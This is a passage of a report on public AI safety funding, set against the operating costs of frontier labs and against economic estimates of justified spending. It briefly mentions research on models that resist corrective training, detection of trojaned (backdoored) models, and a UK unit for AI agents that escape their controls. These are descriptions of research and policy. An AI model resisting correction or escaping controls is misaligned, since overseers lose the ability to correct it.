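In February 2026, AISI and the government said a second round would open that summer. AISI later changed its plans. Its page *The Alignment Project*, written after the first round, says applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. AISI still expects to run other grant programmes for academics.

The page gives no reason. A lack of money is plausible, since the first round had used the whole £27 million and AISI's planned budget fell by £6 million in April. The researchers who would have to assess another 800 applications are also supervising 60 projects. The extra £120 million came too late for a summer round, and the Treasury's description of it mentions testing, research and standards but not grants.

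A university department can usually survive a cancelled funding round because it also has income from students and other grants, but a laboratory that had hired people in expectation of the second round would have needed another source for their salaries within months.

### Other public funders

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a separate body that funds risky projects with large potential benefits, runs Britain's largest single programme of outside safety research. The programme, Safeguarded AI, has a budget of £59 million, more than twice that of the enlarged Alignment Project. ARIA had £800 million for its first five years, according to Times Higher Education's *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses*, and DSIT plans to give it another £1.22 billion from 2026/27 to 2029/30.

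Safeguarded AI aims to provide mathematically rigorous assurances about advanced AI systems. Like the guarantees NSF asked for, these depend on their assumptions. For example, a proof that an AI controller keeps a power grid within safe limits is only as reliable as the model of the grid. If that model is accurate, the proof could be very valuable, since the grid's operator wouldn't need to trust the AI.

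A smaller British scheme, the Laboratory for AI Security Research, started with about £8 million, according to a forum post by Marsh that quotes the government's announcement. It brings together researchers from industry, universities and government to study AI's effects on national security. It also covers using AI for cyber defence and intelligence, so only part of the money would count as safety research.

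These sums are small compared with Britain's overall spending on AI research. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British science, committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, or £400 million a year, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*.

Canada joined the Alignment Project through its own AI safety institute and CIFAR, a research organization that runs the institute's research programme. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four Canadian projects, each of which receives C$165,000 for one year and may be funded for a second. First-year awards total C$660,000, or a little under US$500,000 at 73 US cents to the Canadian dollar. The "$1M" in the title would be roughly consistent with extending some of the projects. The four projects bring the Canadian programme's total to sixteen.

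One of the four deals with failures too rare for ordinary tests to find. By the 3/*n* rule described earlier, ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million conversations without a failure. Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta plans to adapt statistical tools that other fields already use for rare events. A common one is importance sampling, in which the tester makes dangerous situations more frequent and then gives each failure less weight. If a certain type of request is 1,000 times more common in the test than in real use, each failure it causes counts as a thousandth of a failure. The tester needs far fewer conversations, but must have a good idea of which requests are dangerous and how often real users make them.

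Linglong Kong, also at Alberta, is studying whether developers can rely on further training to correct a model that resists it. TrojAI's researchers faced a similar question about repairing trojaned models. One of the other two projects uses game theory to study groups of AI agents, and the other uses simulated particle-physics data to study how models learn. Because the researchers know the rules that generated the data, they can check whether the model has learned them.

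The October 2026 package also funds work on the edge of safety research. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) describes the package as largely aimed at health and security threats from AI. The package includes £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, with a £25 million challenge fund for British companies, and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in important computer systems. Like DARPA's contest, these belong only in the widest total. A new £40 million National Agentic Security Unit is closer to the middle definition because it will detect and respond to AI agents that escape their intended controls. Koopman describes it as developing new monitoring capabilities. Some of that work would be research, but much of what the unit does will probably be emergency response.

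### The sums on a yearly basis

The table assumes that each AISI grant scheme spends its money over two years and that Safeguarded AI does so over four.

| Source of money | Total | £ million a year | $ million a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **AISI's whole budget** | | | |
| 2025/26 | £66m | 66 | 88 |
| 2026/27 to 2029/30, original plan | £240m | 60 | 80 |
| With the extra £120 million | £360m | 90–100 | 121–134 |
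| **Public money for outside research** | | | |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants (estimate) | £1m–£4m | 0.5–2 | 0.7–2.7 |
| Challenge Fund | £5m | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Alignment Project, public share (estimate) | £10m–£15m | 5–7.5 | 7–10 |
| Safeguarded AI | £59m | 15 | 20 |
| Four CIFAR alignment projects | C$0.66m | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| **Private support for the Alignment Project** | | | |
| OpenAI's grant | £5.6m | 2.8 | 3.8 |
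| AWS cloud credits | up to £5m | up to 2.5 | up to 3.4 |

The rows overlap, so adding up the column would count some money twice. AISI's budget pays for much of its grant schemes, and the CIFAR awards are part of the Alignment Project. The table also leaves out the European Commission's safety tenders and research calls, so it gives a minimum for public spending outside the United States.

British public funding for outside safety research, with no money counted twice, is about £23 million to £27 million a year ($30 million to $36 million). More than half of it is spending on Safeguarded AI. The total is about four times what NSF's safety programme cost the American public each year, although NSF's grants were mostly for 2023 and 2024. AISI may soon have much more, £90 million to £100 million, but outside researchers will receive only what its staff decide to award in grants or spend on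 contracts.

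## Public safety spending set against the cost of a frontier lab, 2016 to 2026

Most of the public programmes cost between $5 million and $30 million a year. OpenAI's budget was about that size in its first two years. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending $30 million in less than four hours.

### What labs cost before 2020

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so it had to file public tax returns. It reported spending about $11 million in 2016, including more than $7 million on pay and benefits for 52 people, and about $28.7 million in 2017, including $7.9 million on cloud computing. It probably spent between $46 million and $75 million in 2018. The lower figure assumes that spending rose by the same amount as in 2017, and the higher figure assumes that it rose by the same proportion. The returns are no longer a good guide to its spending from 2019, when OpenAI set up a for-profit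 company and Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion.

DeepMind, the London lab that Google bought in 2014, was already far more expensive. Its company accounts for 2018 show revenue of about £103 million, nearly all from other parts of Google's parent company, and a loss of about £470 million, so its costs were about £570 million, or $760 million. The true cost may be higher if Google supplied some computing power at less than full price.

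The two labs' costs differed by at least a factor of ten, so any claim about "the cost of a lab" in those years depends on which lab is meant. Public programmes compare more favourably with OpenAI, which is also the more relevant comparison because it had no product to sell and was funded by donations.

### Anthropic's costs since 2023

The best recent figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale. Anthropic filed it on 26 October and amended it a week later.

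Operating expenses are a better measure of a lab's cost than the net losses in these documents. According to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), which draws on Reuters' reporting, Anthropic lost $42 billion in 2025, but about $34 billion of that was a non-cash accounting charge for a rise in the estimated value of financing that could later turn into shares. Its operating expenses were $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for computing power and infrastructure.

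Anthropic had an operating loss of $2.98 billion in 2024 and revenue of roughly $380 million, a twelfth of the 2025 figure, so it must have spent about $3.4 billion. Only the compute bill is known for 2023. Josh You puts it at $433 million in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If compute made up 55 to 75 per cent of costs, as it did in the following years, the company spent $580 million to $790 million in total.

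| Anthropic, $ billion | Operating expenses | Compute and infrastructure |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2023 | 0.58–0.79 (estimate) | 0.43 |
| 2024 | about 3.4 | about 2.4 |
| 2025 | 12.65 | 7.33 |
| January to September 2026 | 34.5 | 18.8 |
| Whole of 2026 (estimate) | 52–59 | 29–33 |

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). They cost another $9.863 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Sacra's investor profile, *Anthropic*. Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that total operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.5 billion in the third. The low estimate for the whole year assumes that the fourth quarter cost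 the same as the third, and the high estimate assumes another rise of the same size.

Some of these expenses were not cash. The third quarter included $2 billion for matching employees' donations, which a publicly funded lab could do without, though removing it would lower the year's total by only about 4 per cent. Anthropic also pays its staff partly in shares. Its adjusted profit margin of 15 per cent, which excludes both items, implies costs of about $14.4 billion for the quarter. That figure is too low for this comparison, because researchers accept shares in the expectation that the company will become more valuable, and a lab with no product would have to replace much of that pay with cash.

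About $5 billion of Anthropic's third-quarter bill was for computing power rented at short notice. The company said this "currently costs significantly more" than capacity bought under multi-year contracts (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A lab funded by yearly government budgets would find it hard to sign multi-year contracts, so it might pay more than Anthropic does for the same computing power.

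In late October, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) put the company's commitments at $542 billion to $567 billion. The total in the amended prospectus, which includes leases and later deals, was about $895.4 billion. According to Sacra, $69.8 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026, which is more than the whole company will probably spend in 2026. An earlier draft of the prospectus covered $518 billion of planned spending, about four-fifths of which Anthropic either could not cancel or would have to pay whether or not it used the computers.

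### OpenAI's costs in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI hasn't published a prospectus, so its figures come second-hand. Its costs in 2025 were $34 billion, according to a summary in capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* of audited accounts leaked to the press. Close to half of that went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power.

In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*) and an operating loss of $10.9 billion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*), so its costs were about $20.9 billion. The adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026), a Chinese financial news report based on the *Wall Street Journal*'s account. Including that pay brings the quarter's costs to about $23.5 billion.

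OpenAI therefore costs more than Anthropic. The comparisons below use Anthropic for 2023 and 2026 because its accounts are more detailed and its lower cost makes the comparison more favorable to public spending.

### Research and customers

A lab that sold only safety research wouldn't pay to answer millions of customers' questions, so its costs should be compared with Anthropic's research spending alone. Finding that figure requires separating research from the other costs in the company's published totals.

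Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, used press reports to estimate how Anthropic divided its spending on computing in 2025. It attributed $4.1 billion to research and development and $2.7 billion to serving customers. It inferred the second figure from reports that Anthropic kept 40 per cent of its $4.5 billion revenue after the direct costs of its service, which leaves 60 per cent for those costs. Research and development accounts for 60 per cent of the combined $6.8 billion. That total is reasonably close to the $7.33 billion that the company later reported.

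The prospectus supports a similar conclusion for 2026. Downing (2026) estimates in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of the compute bill in the first half of the year went on serving customers, and that most went on research and development. A research share of 60 to 70 per cent is consistent with both sources. It may be too high for the third quarter, since some of the expensive short-term capacity could have gone to customers.

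Research also needs people, offices and equipment. Anthropic's costs other than compute will be about $23 billion to $26 billion in 2026, but they include sales staff and other things that a pure research lab wouldn't need. If a quarter to a half of these costs are for research, which is a guess, research would cost $23 billion to $36 billion in total in 2026, compared with $52 billion to $59 billion for the whole company. Giving up customers would save roughly half the money, but Anthropic's customers currently pay for nearly all of its costs.

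A safety lab without customers would also lose evidence of misuse. Many dangerous uses of a model come to light only when large numbers of people use it, so a lab that studied misuse would have to get that evidence from another company or pay people to produce it.

### Staying a year behind

A cheaper plan is to train models about as good as last year's best. Much safety research could still be useful, since many methods for testing or controlling a model don't require the newest one. Such a lab might not count as a frontier lab under the definition used at the start, but it would still be a serious lab.

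By the method above, Anthropic's research cost $5.7 billion to $7.8 billion in 2025. That range is an upper limit for repeating the work in 2026, which should cost less because other labs have published some of what works and a follower can skip experiments that failed.

Two Chinese companies suggest how much less. MiniMax and Z.ai both train their own language models, and both had to publish detailed accounts when they sold shares in January 2026. Epoch AI extracted these figures:

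| $ million | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 53 | 27 |
| Computing for research | 142 | 183 |
| Computing for customers | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 48 | 72 |
| Other | 86 | 48 |
| Total costs | 314 | 312 |

These figures are close to the budgets of labs without customers. Z.ai spent only 3 per cent of its money on computing for users. Excluding that computing, MiniMax's annualised costs were about $370 million and Z.ai's about $610 million.

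The two companies are imperfect models for a Western safety lab. Chinese engineers may cost less, and neither company's accounts measure how far its models were behind the best. Their costs have probably also risen since 2025. But their spending is strong evidence that a lab can train a capable model for less than several billion dollars a year. Staying a year behind the best models in 2026 therefore costs somewhere between $0.37 billion and $7.8 billion, and that range is the largest uncertainty in the comparison.

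### Adding up the public side

The known public programmes in 2018 were DARPA's Explainable AI and Assured Autonomy. There are no reliable yearly budget figures for either, so this estimate assumes that each cost $10 million to $25 million a year, or $20 million to $50 million together. DARPA's later GARD programme cost $10 million a year, and $25 million would give about a dozen teams roughly $2 million each. No known public programme was devoted to alignment, and DARPA's previous automated hacking contest had ended in 2016.

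In 2023 the money for outside research came from GARD ($10 million), TrojAI ($4 million to $16 million) and the public share of NSF's safety grants ($7.5 million to $8 million). The AI Cyber Challenge adds $15 million to $25 million under the widest definition. Britain's new taskforce had £100 million, or $67 million to $134 million a year if spread over one or two years. That estimate is high, because the taskforce was still hiring for much of 2023.

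Britain accounts for much of the 2026 total, spending $30 million to $36 million a year on outside researchers. In the United States, DARPA's CLARA programme could be funding four to sixteen teams at up to $1 million a year each. DARPA's AIQ and SABER programmes have no published totals, so the estimate includes $2 million to $20 million for them combined. The 2026 total excludes NSF's grants because NSF committed that money in earlier years.

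| Public spending, $ million a year | 2018 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alignment research | none known | 0–2 | 7–10 |
| Also robustness and assurance | 20–50 | 22–34 | 36–72 |
| Also AI for cybersecurity | 20–50 | 37–59 | 36–83 |
| Also governments' own institutes | 20–50 | 100–190 | 120–200 |

Each row includes the one above it. The last row for 2026 counts the whole budget of Britain's AISI and leaves out the grants that this budget probably already covers. The table also leaves out the cyber defence money that the British government announced in October 2026, because most of it will arrive in later years.

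Public funding for alignment research has grown from zero, but the rest of the outside research budget has grown slowly. The total under the middle definition rose at most from $20 million to $72 million in eight years, and may hardly have risen at all. The large increase is in the last row, which is mostly government spending on staff and computers of their own.

### Public money as a share of lab costs

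The next table shows those sums divided by the total cost of a lab in the same year. The low end of each range is the smallest estimate of public spending divided by the largest estimate of the lab's cost, and the high end is the largest estimate of spending divided by the smallest estimate of cost.

| | 2018, OpenAI | 2023, Anthropic | 2026, Anthropic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Total cost of the lab | $46m–$75m | $580m–$790m | $52bn–$59bn |
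| Alignment research | none known | under 0.4% | 0.01–0.02% |
| Also robustness and assurance | 27–109% | 2.8–5.9% | 0.06–0.14% |
| Also AI for cybersecurity | 27–109% | 4.7–10% | 0.06–0.16% |
| Also governments' own institutes | 27–109% | 13–33% | 0.2–0.4% |

The estimates of public spending are rough, but the errors are small compared with the change over the decade. Even if the true 2026 figure for outside research were five times the estimate, it would be less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's costs. The choice of lab matters more in the early years. The same public spending equals 3 to 7 per cent of DeepMind's costs in 2018, so DeepMind had outgrown the public programmes before OpenAI did.

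Comparing total costs exaggerates the fall somewhat, because OpenAI had almost no customers in 2018 and Anthropic has millions. The fairer measures for 2026 are these:

| Cost of a lab in 2026 | $ billion | Covered by outside research money | Covered if institutes' budgets are added |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Everything Anthropic does | 52–59 | 0.06–0.14% | 0.2–0.4% |
| Research alone | 23–36 | 0.1–0.3% | 0.3–0.9% |
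| Staying a year behind | 0.37–7.8 | 0.5–19% | 1.5–54% |

The middle column of percentages uses the definition that includes robustness and assurance, and the last column uses the widest definition. The cost of research alone is the best comparison for a lab that wants to stay at the frontier, and public spending on AI safety would cover at most a third of 1 per cent of that cost.

The bottom row assumes that a lab a year behind the frontier could run as cheaply as MiniMax did in 2025. All the outside safety money in Britain and the United States might then pay for nearly a fifth of its cost. If this cheapest estimate is right, accepting a year's lag could reduce the gap from a factor of several hundred to about five. The 54 per cent figure is an upper limit, because reaching it would require governments to close their own institutes, cancel every university grant and give all the money to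 one company.

### When a defence programme was as large as OpenAI

Explainable AI, which started in 2017, is the best candidate for a defence programme that once matched OpenAI's whole budget, but it was probably smaller. It cost $10 million to $25 million a year, between a third and nine-tenths of OpenAI's budget in 2017.

Other comparisons bring government spending closer to a lab's costs only by using figures from different years. GARD's $10 million a year was almost exactly what OpenAI spent in 2016, but DARPA didn't invite proposals for GARD until 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. The safest claim is that DARPA's two programmes on trustworthy AI in 2018 may together have cost as much as OpenAI, and very likely cost at least a quarter as much.

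OpenAI's costs have since grown to an annual rate of about $84 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than 1,100 times the highest estimate for 2018. DARPA's programmes remain at the earlier scale, and CLARA limits each team to about $1 million a year.

The gap widened partly because labs began to spend more of their money on compute. In 2016 nearly two-thirds of OpenAI's spending was on people, and a government programme that paid for twenty or thirty researchers could assemble a group of similar size. In 2025 Anthropic spent 58 per cent of its money on compute, which a lab can expand much further than its staff of good researchers. Labs also found customers and investors, so a lab that expects a better model to bring in more revenue can borrow or sell shares to pay for the training. A DARPA programme manager with a good result has no product to sell and depends on Congress to pay for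 another programme.

Josh You estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold. Fourfold growth multiplies spending by 64 over three years. A public budget that grew by 10 per cent a year would rise by a third over the same period, so its size as a share of the lab's compute spending would fall by a factor of almost 50. Neither lab can keep up that pace for long, but Anthropic's commitments for the next 12 months leave little doubt that the share will fall again in 2027.

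### The Alignment Project and one day of computing

Britain's Alignment Project makes the scale easier to picture. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion between 1 January and 30 June 2026. That period had 181 days, so the bill was:

$8,945 million ÷ 181 = $49.4 million a day

The Alignment Project's fund of just over £27 million is about $36.2 million at $1.34 to the pound. At $49.4 million a day, that would have paid for about 17½ hours of Anthropic's computing.

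The public part of the fund, roughly £10 million to £15 million, would have covered between six and a half and ten hours of the lab's costs. A pure research lab, though, wouldn't pay for the computing that serves customers. If research made up 60 to 70 per cent of the daily bill, the full fund would have paid for 25 to 29 hours of research.

The example is already out of date. In the third quarter the bill was $107 million a day, which would have used up the fund in about eight hours and AISI's whole 2025/26 budget, including staff salaries, in less than 20 hours.

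### What the sums leave out

The ratios are relevant only to whether grants like the Alignment Project's could cover a frontier lab's costs. They can't be used to judge whether the grants or a lab's computing would be the better use of $36 million, because a dollar buys different things in each case. Many of the Alignment Project's researchers need little computing, whereas a day of Anthropic's computing might produce only a failed training run. Someone who thinks alignment needs new ideas more than large experiments could reasonably prefer the grants.

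The sums also exclude the labs' own safety research. Anthropic's research budget pays for some work that would meet any of the three definitions, but its published totals don't separate this from work on making models more capable. If Anthropic spent even 1 per cent of its research budget on safety, or $230 million to $360 million, it would exceed all the public spending in the table for 2026.

The public total leaves out several governments, including those of the EU countries, Japan and China, as well as safety projects inside general research programmes. Including them could plausibly double or triple the total, but that wouldn't change its order of magnitude relative to a frontier lab's costs.

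Classified spending is harder to dismiss because nobody outside government knows how large it is. Intelligence agencies have good reasons not to disclose how they test the AI systems they use, or which weaknesses they have found in other countries' systems. But to match even a tenth of Anthropic's research costs, governments would need to spend $2.3 billion to $3.6 billion a year on safety research, at least 30 times the known total for outside work. That is about as much as all openly reported US federal AI contracts, which come to a little under $3 billion a year. Secret safety research on that scale would need thousands of skilled people, and the labs and universities that train and employ them would probably have noticed their absence.

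## How much governments might spend if they priced the risk

Governments could spend far more on safety research than they do now. Since 2021, a US government commission, a group of AI scientists and an economist have each suggested how much would be reasonable. Their suggestions range from about a billion dollars a year to several trillion.

### The commission's $32 billion

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an independent body chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, published its final report in March 2021. It recommended that the government double its non-defence spending on AI research every year, from about $1 billion (Research Professional News, *Academics, industry and officials say $1bn annual public funding should be $32bn*) to $32 billion in 2026 (Peterson, 2021). That would have given AI nearly as much federal research money as medicine.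 An earlier draft, described in MeriTalk's *NSCAI Proposes Doubling Annual AI R&D Funding*, proposed a new National Technology Foundation to fund university and small-business research.

The commission's main concern was American competitiveness, and the money was for AI research of all kinds, so only part of it would have gone to safety.

Spending never came close to the plan. The target for fiscal 2025 was $16 billion, but the government invested roughly $3.3 billion, according to CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*. The federal accounts confirm this figure. NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), a yearly report to Congress on federal computing research, gives estimates for 2025 based on enacted budgets:

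| Federal AI research, fiscal 2025 | $ million |
|---|---:|
| Programmes mainly about AI | 2,357 |
| AI work within other computing programmes | 1,834 |
| Total | 4,191 |
| Less the Pentagon's share | −855 |
| Non-defence total | 3,337 |

A very similar number, $3,316 million, appears on NITRD's website, but it is the amount agencies requested for 2025 and includes some defence offices.

The White House requested about $2.2 billion for non-defence AI research for 2026, or 7 per cent of the $32 billion target for that year. Actual spending may be higher, because agencies often spend more on computing research than they request.

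### A third of every AI research budget

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023; published in *Science* in May 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety. They also argued that developers can't solve most safety problems just by training bigger models, although that works for many capability problems.

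Their broad definition of safety includes overseeing systems that produce false but convincing answers, understanding how models work inside, testing for dangerous abilities and defending against misuse, as well as reducing bias.

Besides grants, they suggested prizes and advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, at an agreed price, if somebody makes one that meets its specification. This would suit a company better than a grant, because the company would be making a sale. But the government would first have to write the specification, and nobody yet knows how to specify a safe general-purpose AI system precisely enough for a contract.

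The US government has not come near the one-third share. A third of its funding for non-defence AI research in 2025 would have been $1.1 billion. NITRD's tables have no separate line for safety, but they show that NIST, CAISI's parent agency, had $55.5 million for all AI research. Even if all of that were safety research, the government would need twenty times as much to reach a third. Some research at other agencies would count too, though the largest share of the funding, 38 per cent, went to the National Institutes of Health, whose main interest in AI is medical.

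The companies' third would be much larger. If Anthropic spends $23 billion to $36 billion on research in 2026, as estimated earlier, a third would be $8 billion to $12 billion. Its accounts don't show how close its safety spending is to that.

### Jones's model

Both proposals started from existing research budgets, while Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, started from the harm that the spending might prevent. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), he used the methods that governments apply to road safety and pollution.

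US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. On that basis, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than US GDP per person, which is about $85,000 a year. Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. Americans responded by cutting back economic activity, which cost nearly 4 per cent of GDP.

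In the model, a typical person divides their income between ordinary consumption, *c*, and reducing the risk from AI, *x*. After a period of several years, AI either kills everyone or doesn't. The person chooses *x* to make this sum as large as possible:

u(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β × *V*

Here u(*c*) is the satisfaction from consumption now, δ(*x*) is the chance of extinction, *V* is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts that value because it lies in the future. Spending more lowers both consumption and the chance of extinction. The best choice is the point at which another dollar of either is worth the same. If *s* is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, that point satisfies:

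*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Jones cautiously sets it at 0.01 and assumes a 1 per cent risk. A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption at $56,000 a year. Multiplying effectiveness, risk and the value of life gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so the person should spend about 1.8 per cent of income.

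The full version replaces the fixed effectiveness with a curve on which each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. Because nobody knows the right numbers, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges:

| Assumption | Baseline | Range |
|---|---:|---:|
| Extinction risk with no spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that spending could ever remove | 50% | 0–100% |
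| Share of that removable risk eliminated by one year's GDP | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

With the baseline values, the best choice is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years. This would fall to 8.3 per cent if the risk were half as large, and to 5.9 per cent if spending could remove only a fifth of the risk. These figures leave out people not yet born, and giving modest weight to future generations raises the baseline figure to 29.5 per cent.

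The best level of spending averages 8.1 per cent of GDP across the simulations. It is at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65 per cent of them and zero in 33 per cent, usually because the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

### Working through the baseline case

Ten years at 15.8 per cent add up to 1.58 years of GDP. Half of the 1 per cent risk is removable, and each year's worth of GDP halves what remains of that half. The risk at the end is therefore:

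0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^1.58 = 0.67%

In dollars, this would cost the United States about $5.3 trillion a year, if GDP is about $33.3 trillion.

That price is too high even on Jones's own assumptions. People would give up 1.58 years of income to lower their chance of dying by a third of a percentage point. Jones values the life they would be protecting at roughly 120 years of consumption, allowing for the ten years that will have passed. A third of 1 per cent of that is 0.4 years, so they would pay about four times what the protection is worth to them. The equations in the March 2025 version seem to base the reduction in risk on ten years of spending, but the cost on only one year of lost consumption.

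With ten years of cost included, the best choice in the baseline case, which assumes a 1 per cent risk, is to spend nothing. Spending becomes worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4 per cent. At a risk of 5 per cent, the best choice is about 8 per cent of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on how the question was worded, so anyone who accepts those estimates still has reason to support enormous spending. In the abstract of the published version, Jones still concludes that at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified in most cases.

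A simpler calculation doesn't need the model. The United States has about 340 million people, so if each life is valued at $10 million, lowering everyone's risk of death by 0.01 percentage points is worth $340 billion. Spread over ten years, that is $34 billion a year, slightly more than the commission's target. A government could justify that budget if it believed that ten years of research had a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe that would kill everyone, even if it doubted that research could halve the risk.

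### Objections to the price

Nobody can show that a research programme would achieve even that much. TrojAI's managers could count how many tampered models a detector caught, but a finance ministry cannot observe a 0.01-percentage-point change in a risk that nobody has measured. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that technical work might not solve the main problems in time. Supporters of more spending can reply that governments learn what works by funding research, and that a small programme can grow if its early results are good. This is a strong argument for spending hundreds of millions of dollars, but a weaker one for committing hundreds of billions before seeing results.

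Experts also disagree about the size of the risk, but *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) argues that this matters less than it seems. In their model, even the AI scientist Yann LeCun's low estimates would justify giving up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year, forever. The planner in their model has more to lose than Jones's typical person, because they assume that AI could raise economic growth to 30 per cent a year. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) questions whether a misaligned superintelligence would harm people at all, and argues that economists should first ask what incentives it would have to help or hurt people.

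Governments routinely prepare for disasters that may never happen, so ministers can start spending before this dispute is settled. But they need a rough estimate of the risk to decide how much to spend. In the corrected version of Jones's baseline, the justified spending rises from nothing at a 2 per cent risk to $2.8 trillion a year at a 5 per cent risk.

A country pays the whole cost of its research but shares the benefit with everyone else. If American researchers discover how to align a powerful model, people in Brazil and Japan will be safer too, so each government has a reason to wait for another to pay. Jones's method partly avoids this problem because it counts only the lives of the people who pay. If the spending is worth its cost to Americans alone, the United States should do it even if nobody else contributes. This argument is weaker for smaller countries. Britain, with about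 a fifth as many people, would gain about a fifth as much from the same discovery at the same value per life. American research also can't protect Americans from a dangerous system built abroad unless the foreign developer uses the results.

Finally, Jones's figures aren't estimates of demand for research. Most of the "spending" during Covid-19 was business lost because people stayed away from shops and offices. A society could likewise reduce the risk from AI without funding more research, by delaying new models or paying for inspectors. Even a government that accepted every number in the model might fund little safety research if it thought a delay was cheaper.

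### The ceilings in dollars

The table compares these sums with Anthropic's total costs of $12.65 billion in 2025 and an estimated $52 billion to $59 billion in 2026:

| Possible yearly budget | $ billion | Compared with Anthropic's costs |
|---|---:|---:|
| A third of US non-defence AI research, 2025 | 1.1 | 9% of 2025 |
| All US non-defence AI research, 2025 | 3.3 | 26% of 2025 |
| A third of the commission's target for 2026 | 10.7 | 18–21% of 2026 |
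| The commission's whole target for 2026 | 32 | 54–62% of 2026 |
| Value to Americans of a 0.01-point cut in risk | 34 | 58–65% of 2026 |
| 1% of US GDP | 333 | about 6 times 2026 |

The first two budgets would come out of existing research funding, so giving them to a lab would take money from university departments and medical researchers. The others would need new money on a scale that Congress has never approved for AI research. Only the last would exceed the lab's costs, and it depends on the most disputed assumptions.

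The United States could afford any of these budgets except perhaps the last. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $1.07 trillion for defence, or 3.22 per cent of GDP. Congress could pay for a frontier lab by trimming that sum slightly, since Anthropic's costs were about 1.2 per cent of it in 2025 and will be about 5 per cent in 2026.

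Congress hasn't chosen to fund AI safety research in proportion to the risk, and recent budget proposals don't point that way. *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding* (Buntz, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the White House asked for $1.5 trillion in total defence resources, 42 per cent more than the year before, and a 10 per cent cut to non-defence research. The US also chose to give CAISI a budget of about $10 million, and the UK originally chose to plan a flat budget for AISI, though both countries could have paid more.

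### Certifying nuclear weapons without exploding them

Congress spends billions of dollars a year on assurance for nuclear weapons. The United States has not tested one by exploding it since 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, but it still needs to know that its weapons are safe and will work.

During the Cold War, engineers built warheads and tested them. Physics Today's *The big science of stockpile stewardship* describes how the weapons laboratories replaced these tests with a detailed scientific understanding of the warheads. They inspect weapons from the stockpile for signs of ageing, do experiments on the materials and use the results to improve computer simulations of an explosion. Some experiments are "subcritical", meaning they use nuclear material but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. Each year the laboratories'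 findings go into a report to the president and Congress on whether the weapons remain safe, secure and effective.

This work belongs to a budget line called Stockpile Research, Technology, and Engineering. The line cost $3.20 billion in fiscal 2025, according to the *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the budget request from NNSA, the agency that maintains the weapons. That is nearly as much as the government spent on all non-defence AI research. The cost rose to $3.31 billion in 2026, plus $368 million from a separate law, and the agency has requested $4.57 billion for 2027. The line also pays for designing weapons, so assurance alone costs less.

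Congress may not fund the full request. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) reports that the House Appropriations Committee approved $5.4 billion less than the agency requested for all its weapons work, with cuts to many programmes. The $22.1 billion the committee approved is still more than the regular 2026 budget.

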